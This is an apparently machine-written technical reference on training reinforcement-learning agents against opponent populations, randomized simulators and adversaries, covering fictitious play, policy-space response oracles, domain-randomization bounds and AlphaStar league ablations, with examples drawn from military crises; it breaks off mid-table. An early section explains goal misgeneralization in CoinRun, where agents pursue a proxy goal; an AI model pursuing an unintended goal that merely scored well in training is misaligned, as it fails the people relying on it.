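# Training AI agents against varied opponents and randomized environments to prepare them for unfamiliar crises

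## Why agents fail in unfamiliar situations, and three ways to widen their training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a game or simulated world, receives a numerical score, and is adjusted so that actions that scored well become more likely. Agents trained this way have beaten the best humans at Go and chess, but they often fail when an opponent or situation differs from those they practised on. Researchers have tried to fix this by training agents against a population of varied opponents, in a simulator whose properties change at random, or alongside an adversary that scores by making the agent fail. All three methods use a simulator that people built. A real crisis, such as a blockade, a border standoff or an air campaign, involves other parties with their own plans, and it is an open question how well this training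 prepares an agent for what they do.

### A runner, a coin and a wall

CoinRun is a small video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on it, and the game shows most of the basic vocabulary at work. One attempt, from start to finish, is an episode. The reward is the score: 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent turns what it observes (here, the pixels on the screen) into actions. Training means playing a great many episodes and adjusting the network toward the actions that brought reward. In the standard notation, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the policy π should maximize

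J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ],

the expected sum of the rewards rₜ at each time step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a late reward count for less than an early one.

The E stands for an average. In training, that average is taken over the training distribution, meaning the opponents and environments the agent meets, weighted by how often it meets each. A program generates CoinRun's levels, so the obstacles vary a good deal, but in the training levels of Langosco and colleagues the coin always stood at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still clearing the obstacles on the way. Everywhere the agent had practised, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, so the training score was the same whichever habit it learned.

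Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and they distinguish it from the simpler failure in which an agent does nothing useful in an unfamiliar situation. The difference affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the point that a better model of how the world works may help an incompetent agent but can make a misdirected one more effective at the wrong thing.

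Including displaced coins in training may help little if they are rare. Suppose the coin is moved in one level out of a hundred. A policy that always runs right earns 10 in the other ninety-nine levels and, at worst, nothing in that one, so it averages at least 9.9 out of a possible 10. As Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, training does not always find the exact optimum, so it may stop at a policy this close to it. If displaced coins are the norm after training, the same policy earns almost nothing.

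Training cannot include every situation that an agent will meet in a complex world. How well it prepares the agent depends on its coverage, the extent to which it includes situations like those met later or teaches behaviour that carries over to them. For example, a runner that has chased coins all over the screen will probably cope when one appears in a new spot. Researchers check coverage with a held-out test, an evaluation on opponents, partners, tasks or rules kept out of training.

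### When the situation includes someone else

Ding distinguishes single-agent learning, where the environment follows fixed dynamics and does not respond strategically, from games, where opponents can model the learner's behaviour, adapt to it and exploit its weaknesses. For example, a coin does not move because the runner has a habit of ignoring it, but an opponent might.

Rock-paper-scissors can illustrate the game theory terms for this. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player wins, the other loses. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents, such as always playing paper against someone who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each hand a third of the time. A policy's exploitability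 is how much an opponent can gain against it by playing a best response. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 per game, while the equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0.

Always playing rock also wins every game against someone who always plays scissors, so a high win rate against particular opponents is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. In large games nobody can compute an exact best response, so researchers train an agent to find an approximate one, as in *Approximate exploitability* (2020). An approximation can reveal a weakness but cannot show that none exists.

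Most crises are mixed-motive rather than zero-sum, meaning that the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. Each would like the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Thomas Schelling, who introduced the term "mixed-motive", described the relation between such players as "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition" (quoted in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, 2020).

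Equilibrium is somewhat less appealing in these games because a policy from which nobody gains by deviating alone can still lead to a bad result for everyone. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two prisoners serve 2 years each if both lie and 7 years each if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor serves 1 year and the liar 8. Each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both confess and serve 7 years.

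### Opponents, environments and adversaries

The easiest way to give an agent an opponent is self-play, in which a policy trains against current or past copies of itself, as when a chess program plays both sides of the board. The opponents improve as the learner does, but self-play can also cycle through strategies without making progress. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with an agent that favours rock, whose successor learns paper, whose successor learns scissors, until rock wins again. The usual remedy is an opponent population, a stored set of different policies from which training draws the learner's opponents and to which it adds new policies as they appear. Some populations include exploiters, which are agents trained to beat particular opponents whether or not they are strong against others. League training, which DeepMind used for the video game StarCraft II, combines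 exploiters with agents trained to beat everyone. All these methods vary the opponents' behaviour. Developers choose the starting policies and the rule for matching opponents, and the learning process produces most of the remaining variation. The legal moves, the number of players and the payoffs stay as the game's designers wrote them.

The phrase "population-based training" can cause confusion because it also has an older meaning. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) used it to describe a way of tuning hyperparameters, the settings (such as the size of each learning step) that govern a training run. Many runs proceed in parallel. A run that performs worse than the others copies the network and settings of a better one, changes the settings slightly and continues training. The networks don't have to play each other, and the method works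 for translation programs as well as game-playing ones.

Domain randomization varies the simulated world rather than the opponents. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws properties such as friction, mass or lighting at random from chosen ranges, and the policy has to cope with the values drawn. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave an early statement of the idea in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, for a vision system that locates objects on a table. They varied the textures, the lights, the camera's position within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, and the number of irrelevant objects on the table, from none to ten, but kept the table's height fixed. They did not try to make the images realistic, and hoped that with enough variety the real world would look like "just another variation".

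A person usually decides which properties to vary and how wide each range should be. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, find that developers still set the ranges largely by trial and error, although language models now write some of them. Automatic versions widen each range once the policy performs well enough within the current one, as *Physical AI* (2026) explains, but they don't vary properties that nobody listed. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), the policy will be able to perform in the target setting if the setting's true properties lie inside the chosen range. The target setting may also contain factors that the designer never thought to vary.

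Random draws don't target the agent's weaknesses, so a dangerous combination of properties may rarely come up. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning replaces the random draws with a second learner. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) start from a simulated walker that has trained on carpet and must later walk on ice. They argue that it is infeasible to list every way in which training and reality might differ, but that many of the differences act on the body like extra forces. They therefore train an adversary that pushes on the walker's feet and whose reward is the negative of the walker's. The walker and the adversary take turns learning, with the other's policy held fixed each time. This moves training from an average objective, the expected score over the training distribution, toward a worst-case objective, the score against the hardest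 member of a set.

The adversary chooses the disturbance, but the designer limits where and how hard it can push. An adversary with no strength leaves ordinary training unchanged, while one with too much can stop the agent from ever succeeding. In a related design, the adversary builds the environment itself. To keep it from building impossible ones, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) adds a second agent and rewards the adversary for regret, measured here as how much the second agent outscores the first in the same environment. An unsolvable maze earns the adversary nothing because both agents fail. In CoinRun, such an adversary would have an incentive to move the coin away from the wall.

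In both designs, the adversary gains only when the agent fails. Few governments in a standoff have that incentive, because they have goals of their own and would usually prefer to avoid a catastrophe that hurts them too. The hardest opponent for the agent may therefore not resemble the one it is likely to face.

### What another party can change

Strategic novelty is unfamiliarity that comes from what another party does or can do, and it is one part of a wider subject. *NovPhy* (2023) gives the broader definition used in a research programme of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Under that definition, a situation is novel if it violates an agent's explicit or implicit assumptions about the outside world, including other agents. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, by Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), applies the programme's eight-level hierarchy of new objects,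 agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The hierarchy covers difficult terrain and broken sensors as well as enemies. This reference uses its own coarser division into new values, new strategies and new rules, which covers only what other parties bring about.

An agent may face a new value, meaning a known quantity at a level it has not practised with. Chadwick and colleagues describe a simulated fighter jet, flown by an AI agent, that has to destroy an ammunition store while evading two surface-to-air missile launchers. The missiles' range stays fixed during training. When it later increases, the launchers shoot the jet down before it reaches the target. The agent does not detect the change and keeps losing aircraft in the same way.

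A new strategy combines known moves into a plan the agent has not encountered. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, Serbian forces unexpectedly used missiles with radar emission control, one of several surprises that Chadwick and colleagues list. Any air-combat simulator could include switching a radar on or off, but an agent trained in one might never have faced an opponent that used that move this way.

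New rules change what the parties can do, who they are or what they want. Suppose an agent has practised naval blockades between two states, and a third government begins to escort merchant ships through the blockade. The agent's simulator had no way to represent a third player. "New rules" is a narrower category than novelty in *NovGrid* (2022), which treats every kind of novelty as the transformation of one game into another.

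The line between a new value and a change of rules is not sharp. If a missile flies 51 kilometres when the agent's model allows for 50, the new value matters little. But a range that leaves no safe route to the target removes one of the agent's moves, which is close to a change of rules.

Each method plausibly helps with a different kind of unfamiliar situation. Randomization can prepare an agent for new values of a quantity, provided that the designers chose to vary that quantity and made its range wide enough. Training against a population of opponents can prepare it for new strategies, because the moves already exist in the simulator and some other agent may find the combination. A trained adversary can search for both kinds of problem, but only through the parts of the simulation it controls. None of the three methods adds moves, players or payoffs that the simulator leaves out, so an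 agent that meets these depends entirely on behaviour that carries over from training.

### Crises, and what counts as coping with them

Crises are hard to train for partly because they are rare. Military records are often too thin or too unreliable to train on, as Chadwick and colleagues note, so developers rely on simulators, which cover only what their builders thought of. Trial and error in real crises would also do too much harm, and nobody can run a few thousand wars for practice. Pinto and colleagues call real-world training too expensive, dangerous and slow even for robots.

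Unlike a slippery floor, other parties can exploit an agent's weaknesses. An opponent who discovers that an agent always backs down after a certain signal has every reason to send it again. A weakness that surfaced in one training episode out of a hundred can then come up in every real encounter, so the average training score no longer predicts much. Other parties' motives also differ from those in training. Dafoe and colleagues consider pure conflict relatively rare in the real world, while many of the best-known successes of multi-agent learning come from zero-sum games such as Go, two-player poker and StarCraft.

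The standard here for an agent in an unfamiliar situation is that it avoids disaster, even if it fails to achieve its goal. Expecting it to win would be unreasonable. Chadwick and colleagues score their jet similarly: it earns 1 for destroying the target without friendly losses, 0.5 for breaking off the mission in time and without losses, and 0 for losing aircraft or running out of time. They read a score of 0.5 as a sign that the agent noticed the change and understood enough of it to stop. In a mixed-motive crisis, disaster includes a war that neither side wanted, so an agent that prevails by running a high risk of such a war has not behaved sensibly, even if no war breaks out.

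The standard has two weak points. First, an agent that turned back from every mission would get half a point each time, so caution in strange situations is worth something only if the agent also does its job in familiar ones. Second, a government facing an ultimatum may not be able to break off the way a jet can fly home, and doing nothing until the deadline passes can itself be the disaster.

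## What theory guarantees, and for which opponents and environments

Naive self-play trains each new policy only to beat the latest one, so in rock-paper-scissors it can cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever. Each policy beats its predecessor every time but is just as exploitable.

### Fictitious play

George Brown published fictitious play in 1951 as a way for computers to solve games. Each player keeps a record of the other's past moves. In each round, each player plays the move that would have scored best against that whole record, and then both add the new moves to their records.

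Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out exactly how this process runs in rock-paper-scissors when ties between equally good moves go to rock first and paper second. Both players open with rock, then play paper for three rounds, until the record contains enough paper to make scissors the best reply. They play scissors for five rounds and rock for seven, and each later run is also two rounds longer than the last. After 9k² rounds, for any whole number k, the record holds 3k² − 2k rocks, 3k² papers and 3k² + 2k scissors. These counts are 280, 300 and 320 after 900 rounds, and 29,800, 30,000 and 30,200 after 90,000. An opponent who knew these frequencies could gain about 0.022 points per game after 900 rounds and 0.0022 after 90,000.

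The players' moves never settle down. Around round 90,000, the players repeat the same move about 600 times in a row, and anyone who noticed could beat them every time. Only the average over the whole record approaches the equilibrium. An agent built this way therefore has to pick its moves at random from the record, because the latest policy alone would again have an exploitability of 1.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. In such a game, an equilibrium policy earns at least the game's value (the score a player can secure with the best possible play) against any opponent who keeps to the rules, even one whose strategy never came up in training. Training that gets close enough to equilibrium therefore fully solves the problem of new strategies in these games.

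Fictitious play can take very long to get close to equilibrium. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap to equilibrium, meaning what the two players could gain in total by switching to best responses, always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but it works only if ties between equally good moves are broken in the least favorable way. Wang then built a game with ten moves per player that has no ties after the first round and in which the gap shrinks only as fast as 1/∛t. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct, for every whole number k from 2 upward, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), so no single power of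 t gives a guaranteed rate for all games. They verified the construction in the proof checker Lean. In their game with 76 moves, k is 8, so cutting the gap to a tenth eventually takes 100 million times as many rounds. They designed these games to be slow, and fictitious play probably converges faster in most games, but a developer cannot work out when to stop from Robinson's theorem alone.

### Policy-space response oracles

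Fictitious play needs a list of every move and its payoffs. Nobody can write such a list for a video game, where a strategy is a plan for thousands of successive decisions. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, keep a table of trained policies instead. Their method, policy-space response oracles, is a loop:

1. Start with a small population, usually one policy that acts at random.
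2. Play the policies against each other in the simulator and record the average scores in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture over the population, that is, a probability for each policy.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture, which makes it an approximate best response.
5. Add the new policy to the population, fill in the missing entries of the table and return to step 3.

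Several older methods differ only in step 3. The naive self-play described above puts all the weight on the latest policy, while fictitious play weights every policy equally. The double oracle algorithm takes its weights from the Nash equilibrium of the current table. League training favours opponents that the learner tends to lose to.

Suppose double oracle starts with rock. The best response is paper. In a table with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Naive self-play would now train against scissors alone and return to rock. Double oracle keeps all three in its table and computes an equilibrium of one third each. It then stops because no new policy can gain against that equilibrium.

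Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player games, but Lanctot and colleagues point out that it may have to add every strategy in the game first. The guarantee also requires exact best responses. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate ones and can miss a winning reply, as Go programs trained by self-play have done.

Even when the best responses are exact, a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents also gets no practice in situations that equilibrium play never reaches, and a clumsy or eccentric opponent may lead it there. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the population some minimum probability of being the opponent. In Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, their agents won more from a fixed set of weaker opponents than agents trained by a neural-network version of fictitious play, but the fictitious-play agents were less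 exploitable. A population can thus be tuned to exploit other players' mistakes or to avoid its own, and these aims conflict somewhat.

### How many policies a population needs

The necessary size depends on the game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) observe that differences between strategies are partly a matter of skill and partly cyclic. A chess master beats a club player, who beats a beginner. But among players of similar skill, one style may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. They propose that the games people enjoy have a huge number of styles at middling skill, few near the top, and few at the very bottom, since it is hard to lose to everybody. If height stands for skill and width for the number of styles, the game has the shape of a spinning top.

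The middle is extremely wide. Two Go players could use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, then win or lose on purpose according to a table fixed beforehand. They could exchange about 1,000 bits this way before the result is settled, and Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, but an untrained network might start somewhere among them.

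In a simplified model, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Training keeps a population of fixed size, and a new strategy replaces a member only if it beats all current members. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this process reaches the highest layer if the population has at least as many members as there are strategies in the lowest layer that any member occupies, or in the largest layer if all members start below it. This works because once the population contains every strategy in a layer, any strategy that beats them all must come from a higher layer. A population that begins by imitating skilled humans starts above the largest layer, so it needs fewer members to keep improving.

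Real games don't divide so neatly, so they also prove a version for Nash clusters. The first cluster consists of the strategies played in the game's equilibrium. The second consists of the strategies played in the equilibrium of the game that remains after the first cluster is removed, and so on. If a population contains a whole cluster, any policy that beats every member belongs to a better cluster.

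To test the effect of population size, researchers sampled about 1,000 players for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, using search programs of varying strength. Their simulated training repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest sampled player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among players, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest player in almost every experiment. This tests the geometry of the games more than learning, because the program chose each new member from the players already sampled.

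Calculating the critical population size in advance requires searching the entire game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. Some games also lack the spinning-top shape. In Blotto, where two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, the number of strategies that a player must mix keeps growing with skill. In an artificial example called the Disc game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. Czarnecki and colleagues expect the spinning top in games that people play for enjoyment, because players want to feel that practice makes them better. People don't select blockades or border standoffs for that quality, so these crises may well resemble Blotto more than Go.

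### When interests partly coincide

Most of these results are for two-player zero-sum games, and they are much weaker in mixed-motive situations. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Lloyd Shapley discovered in 1964 a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges to a Nash equilibrium. Fictitious play does converge in some other classes of game. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists two-player games with two moves each, under a particular rule for ties, and potential games, which include games in which all players want exactly the same thing.

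Even where training converges, it guarantees less. In one version of the game of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves scores 1, and the one who swerves scores −1. Both score 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. In one equilibrium, the first driver goes straight and the second swerves. In another, they do the reverse. In a third, each goes straight at random one time in ten. Suppose one government trains its agent as the first driver in a run that settles on the first equilibrium, and a rival trains its agent as the second driver in a run that settles on the second. Each agent learns a best response to its training partner, but when the two agents meet, both go straight and crash.

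In a two-player zero-sum game, developers can pair equilibrium policies from different runs, and each will still secure the game's value. But in mixed-motive games, and in any game with three or more players, a policy can be part of an equilibrium and still do terribly against a player who learned a different equilibrium. For this reason, Lanctot and colleagues describe responses to a single equilibrium as overfitted. A larger population may include partners from several equilibria, but the theorems above do not establish which one a real government will follow.

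### Three ways to weigh the possibilities

Developers can avoid the question of equilibrium by listing the opponents or environments that they consider possible and deciding how to weigh them. Let U be the list, ν the training distribution over it, and V(π, e) the expected score of policy π against a member e. The average objective is to maximize

E[V(π, e)], with e drawn from ν.

The worst-case objective is to maximize

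min V(π, e), over all e in U.

Conditional value at risk lies between the two. It is the average score over the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α(π) = max over c of { c − (1/α) · E[max(c − V(π, e), 0)] }.

When α = 1, conditional value at risk equals the average objective. As α approaches 0, it approaches the score against the hardest member with nonzero probability. The average objective and conditional value at risk both require an estimate of how common each member is, while the worst-case objective requires only a list of the members.

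The choice can affect what an agent does. In a hypothetical standoff, the agent can hold firm or offer the other side a way out. The other side is either a bluffer, who backs down when the agent holds firm, or an aggressor, who fights.

| | Against a bluffer | Against an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | +2 | −10 |
| Offer a way out | 0 | −1 |

Suppose 5% of opponents are aggressors. Holding firm scores −10 against an aggressor and 2 against anyone else, while offering scores −1 and 0. Holding firm averages 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 and offering averages −0.05, so training on the average score produces an agent that holds firm. Training on the worst case produces an agent that offers, because its worst score is −1 rather than −10. Conditional value at risk averages the scores over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 10%, aggressors make up half of those cases, so holding firm scores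 −4 and offering scores −0.5, and the trained agent offers. Above α = 27.5%, this objective favors holding firm.

The average objective is only as reliable as the estimate that 5% of opponents are aggressors. If the fraction is p, holding firm scores 2 − 12p on average and offering scores −p, so offering becomes the better choice once p exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. A government that has faced only a few comparable crises could hardly tell whether p is 5% or 20%.

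The worst-case objective avoids that problem, but which action it treats as safe depends entirely on which opponents the developers list. Suppose the real opponent is of a type nobody thought of, a government that takes any offer as a sign of weakness and escalates. Against it, offering scores −20 and holding firm scores 0. The cautious agent makes an offer because that guaranteed −1 or better against the listed opponents, and it now gets −20. Had the developers included this opponent, the worst case would have been −10 for holding firm and −20 for offering, so an agent trained on the same objective would have held firm. An agent allowed to randomize would do better still by holding firm with probability 19/29, for a worst expected score of about −6.9.

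Putting an event on the list does not ensure that the agent practises it. An event with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each episode has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million episodes (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63). Raising that to 95% takes about three million episodes. Even then, the event would hardly affect the average score, like the rare displaced coins in CoinRun.

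### What randomized simulators guarantee

Domain randomization usually pursues the average objective, but the agent will then have to work in one particular environment. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, asked how much it can lose there. They model the simulator as a set of M environments that share the same states and actions but differ in their dynamics, for example in friction. The policy has a memory, so its next action can depend on everything that has happened in the episode. They measure the sim-to-real gap,

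Gap(π) = V*(real) − V^π(real),

where V*(real) is the best possible score in the real environment over an episode of H steps, and V^π(real) is the score of the trained policy. With at most one point available per step, the gap cannot exceed H.

Their main results rest on three assumptions. The real environment is in the set. From any state, the agent can reach any other within D steps on average if it chooses its actions well. And training finds the policy with the highest possible average over the set, each member being equally likely. The gap is then at most of order

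D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)).

This gap grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer. If the environments are clearly different from each other, the gap grows only with a power of the logarithm of H.

Memory makes this possible. When environments are easy to tell apart, an agent that knows the list of possible environments can begin with actions whose results differ between them, rule out those that don't fit what it observes, and act optimally in the one that remains. Suppose such a policy loses at most C points in any environment. The policy with the best average then loses at most C on average, so its losses across all M environments add up to at most M × C. At worst, the entire loss occurs in the real environment, so the bound weakens as the number of environments grows. For continuous ranges, Chen and colleagues divide by the probability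 of drawing an environment close to the real one, so making the ranges of three properties ten times wider can make the bound a thousand times weaker. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real environment, but they weaken the guarantee for each environment inside them.

Two of their counterexamples matter more for crises than the bounds do. In one, the agent makes a single irreversible choice among M options at the start. Only one option ever gives a reward, and which one depends on the environment. The agent cannot find out before it chooses, so it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/M and then gets no reward for the rest of the episode. Memory doesn't help because the information comes too late. In the invented standoff, an agent that could hold firm for a day, watch the reaction and then change course might learn which opponent it faced. But if holding firm for a day starts the war,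 the agent learns this only after the war has begun.

The other counterexample concerns rare environments. One action always gives half a point. A second gives less than a quarter of a point in all environments but one, where it gives a full point. Episodes last 100 steps, and there are 405 environments. Trying the second action once loses at least a quarter of a point in each of 404 environments, or 101 points in total, and can gain at most 50 in the remaining one. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it, and loses half a point at every step if the rare environment is the real one. This happens even though the real environment was in the training set and training worked perfectly.

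More data about the real system can help in choosing the ranges. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that fits the distribution of simulator settings to recordings from the real system and then trains on that distribution. They prove that, as the recordings accumulate, the fitted distribution concentrates on the true settings. The proof assumes that the simulator can reproduce the real dynamics and gives every recorded event a positive probability, and that the recordings include situations in which different settings would lead to different results. Without such situations, the method converges only to a group of settings that fit the recordings equally well. For example, a state's peacetime behaviour may be as consistent with a bluffer as with an aggressor.

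Fickinger and colleagues also consider a simulator that cannot reproduce reality. Their bound then gains a penalty of 4H²Δ, where Δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real and simulated probabilities of what happens next (0 if identical, 1 if they have no outcome in common). In an episode of 100 steps with at most one point per step, the penalty reaches the maximum possible loss once Δ is 0.0025. A single situation in which another party responds with a move the simulator lacks can raise Δ to as much as 1. The bound then guarantees nothing, although the agent may still cope.

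Opponents fit this framework as long as their policies are fixed, since a fixed policy, even one that reacts to the agent, is just another part of the environment. But if an opponent studies the agent and changes its policy between encounters, recordings of its earlier behavior no longer show how it behaves.

### Behaviour that carries beyond the set

Each of these guarantees holds only for a set of strategies or environments that the designers fixed in advance. That set can be enormous. For example, an equilibrium policy for a two-player zero-sum game is safe against every strategy the rules allow, including those nobody has thought of. But the designers also fixed the rules, and the guarantee no longer holds if a third player joins or a new move becomes available.

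A guarantee is only a lower bound, however. An agent trained on a large enough set may learn something more general than how to handle each member, and then do well in situations that no theorem covers. Tobin and colleagues hoped for this when they randomized their images. The role of memory in Chen and colleagues' work suggests how it could happen. With thousands of training environments, it is easier to learn to try something informative, see what happens and adjust than to memorize a response to each. This procedure might also work in an environment outside the training set, at least if the agent can recover from a bad first try.

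Lanctot and colleagues offer some evidence for this. In their game of laser tag, two agents with a limited view of a small map score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. When pairs of agents had simply learned side by side, replacing one agent with one from a separate training run cut the pair's combined score by 34%, 63% and 72% on three maps. With a scaled-up version of policy-space response oracles, the losses were 5.5%, 8.2% and 15%. Agents playing the partners they had trained with scored about 7% less under this method than under the simpler one on two of the maps, and more on the third. So practice against a population prepared these agents for opponents they had never met. But those opponents came from the same training method on the same map and differed only in the random numbers used, and the rules of the game stayed the same.

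## Ablation experiments on league training in StarCraft II

In Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag, practice against a population prepared agents for partners they had never met, but the comparison does not show which features of a population matter. Researchers can find this out with an ablation experiment, in which they train several versions of a system, each lacking one part, and compare how well they perform. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports detailed ablations of AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that introduced league training.

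In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, construct buildings, train armies and research technologies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Players see only what their own units can see, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is planning. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. Many strategies beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

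### The three kinds of agent

To begin AlphaStar's training, Vinyals and colleagues collected 971,000 games by players in the top 22% and trained one network per race to imitate the players by predicting their actions. The resulting policies already played better than 84% of ranked players, and every agent in the league started from one of them.

League training then ran for 44 days. Twelve agents learned at the same time, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league. These copies, called players, no longer learned but remained available as opponents. By the end there were almost 900 of them.

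| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Current main agents and all stored players | Main agents, current and past | All stored players |
| When a copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
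| Reset to the imitation policy | Never | Each time a copy joins | One time in four when a copy joins |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to use in the end. They play 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against stored players of every kind. The remaining 15% are against past main exploiters and against past main agents that the current agent used to beat but no longer can. If there are no such opponents, these games also become self-play.

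A main exploiter only has to beat the main agents. It looks for a strategy that works against them, then resets to the imitation policy so that its next search may find a different one. A newly reset exploiter would lose almost every game against the current main agents and learn little, so it plays older versions of them in half of its games and whenever its chance of winning is below 20%. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league.

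An exploiter's plan can be easy to beat once an opponent knows about it. In the Protoss-against-Protoss games, Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

### Choosing whom to play

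Fictitious play draws opponents from all past policies equally. Late in training the learner beats most of them nearly every time, and such games teach it little, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains. AlphaStar uses prioritized fictitious self-play instead. If the learner beats a stored player with probability x, that player gets the weight

(1 − x)^p,

where p is a positive number that the developers choose. The probability of meeting a player is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With p = 2 and three stored players, the calculation runs as follows:

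| Learner's win rate x | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 76% |

If p were 0, each player would get a third of the games, as in fictitious play. If p were 10, the hardest player would get 99.7% of them. Raising p therefore moves training from the average objective toward the worst-case objective.

The rule makes a large difference when a rare opponent usually beats the agent. Suppose a main agent wins 90% of its games against each of 899 players but only 10% against a single exploiter. If opponents were drawn with equal probability, the agent would face the exploiter in about 0.1% of its games and could nearly ignore it. With p = 2, it would face the exploiter in about 8% of its games.

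Opponents that are much too strong also teach a learner little. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore use the weight x(1 − x), which is highest for opponents that the learner beats half the time. In the three-player example, the shares would be 21%, 58% and 21%.

Neither weight can create a new strategy, because both only set how often the learner faces players already in the league. New strategies have to come from the learning agents or from people.

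### What the exploiters and the sampling rule add

The ablations used a simplified setting with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and at most 10 billion training steps. Except in experiments on the league's composition, only main agents took part, splitting their games equally between self-play and prioritized fictitious self-play. Vinyals and colleagues gave each version an Elo rating, a number that summarizes how often a player wins, based on 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. On their scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, and the strongest built-in bot they rated scores 603.

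A league of main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824, a total gain of 284 points. Under the paper's rating formula, a player rated that much higher than its opponent wins about two games in three.

The experiments also measured relative population performance, which is a league's expected score against another league when each chooses the mixture of its agents that is hardest for the other to beat. It rose from 6% to 35% when main exploiters were added, and to 62% when league exploiters were added too. Elo ratings rose much less steeply, as one would expect if exploiters mostly remove specific weaknesses, which hardly affect an average over many opponents.

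The effect of exploiters is somewhat uncertain for two reasons. Of the 57 test agents behind the Elo ratings, 20 were league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so a league with exploiters had practised against similar opponents. Adding exploiters also meant training more agents, which probably took more computing power in total. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, suspect but did not test that main agents would have improved about as much if they had spent their games against league exploiters on fictitious self-play instead.

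A separate comparison, with no exploiters, varied how main agents choose their opponents:

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
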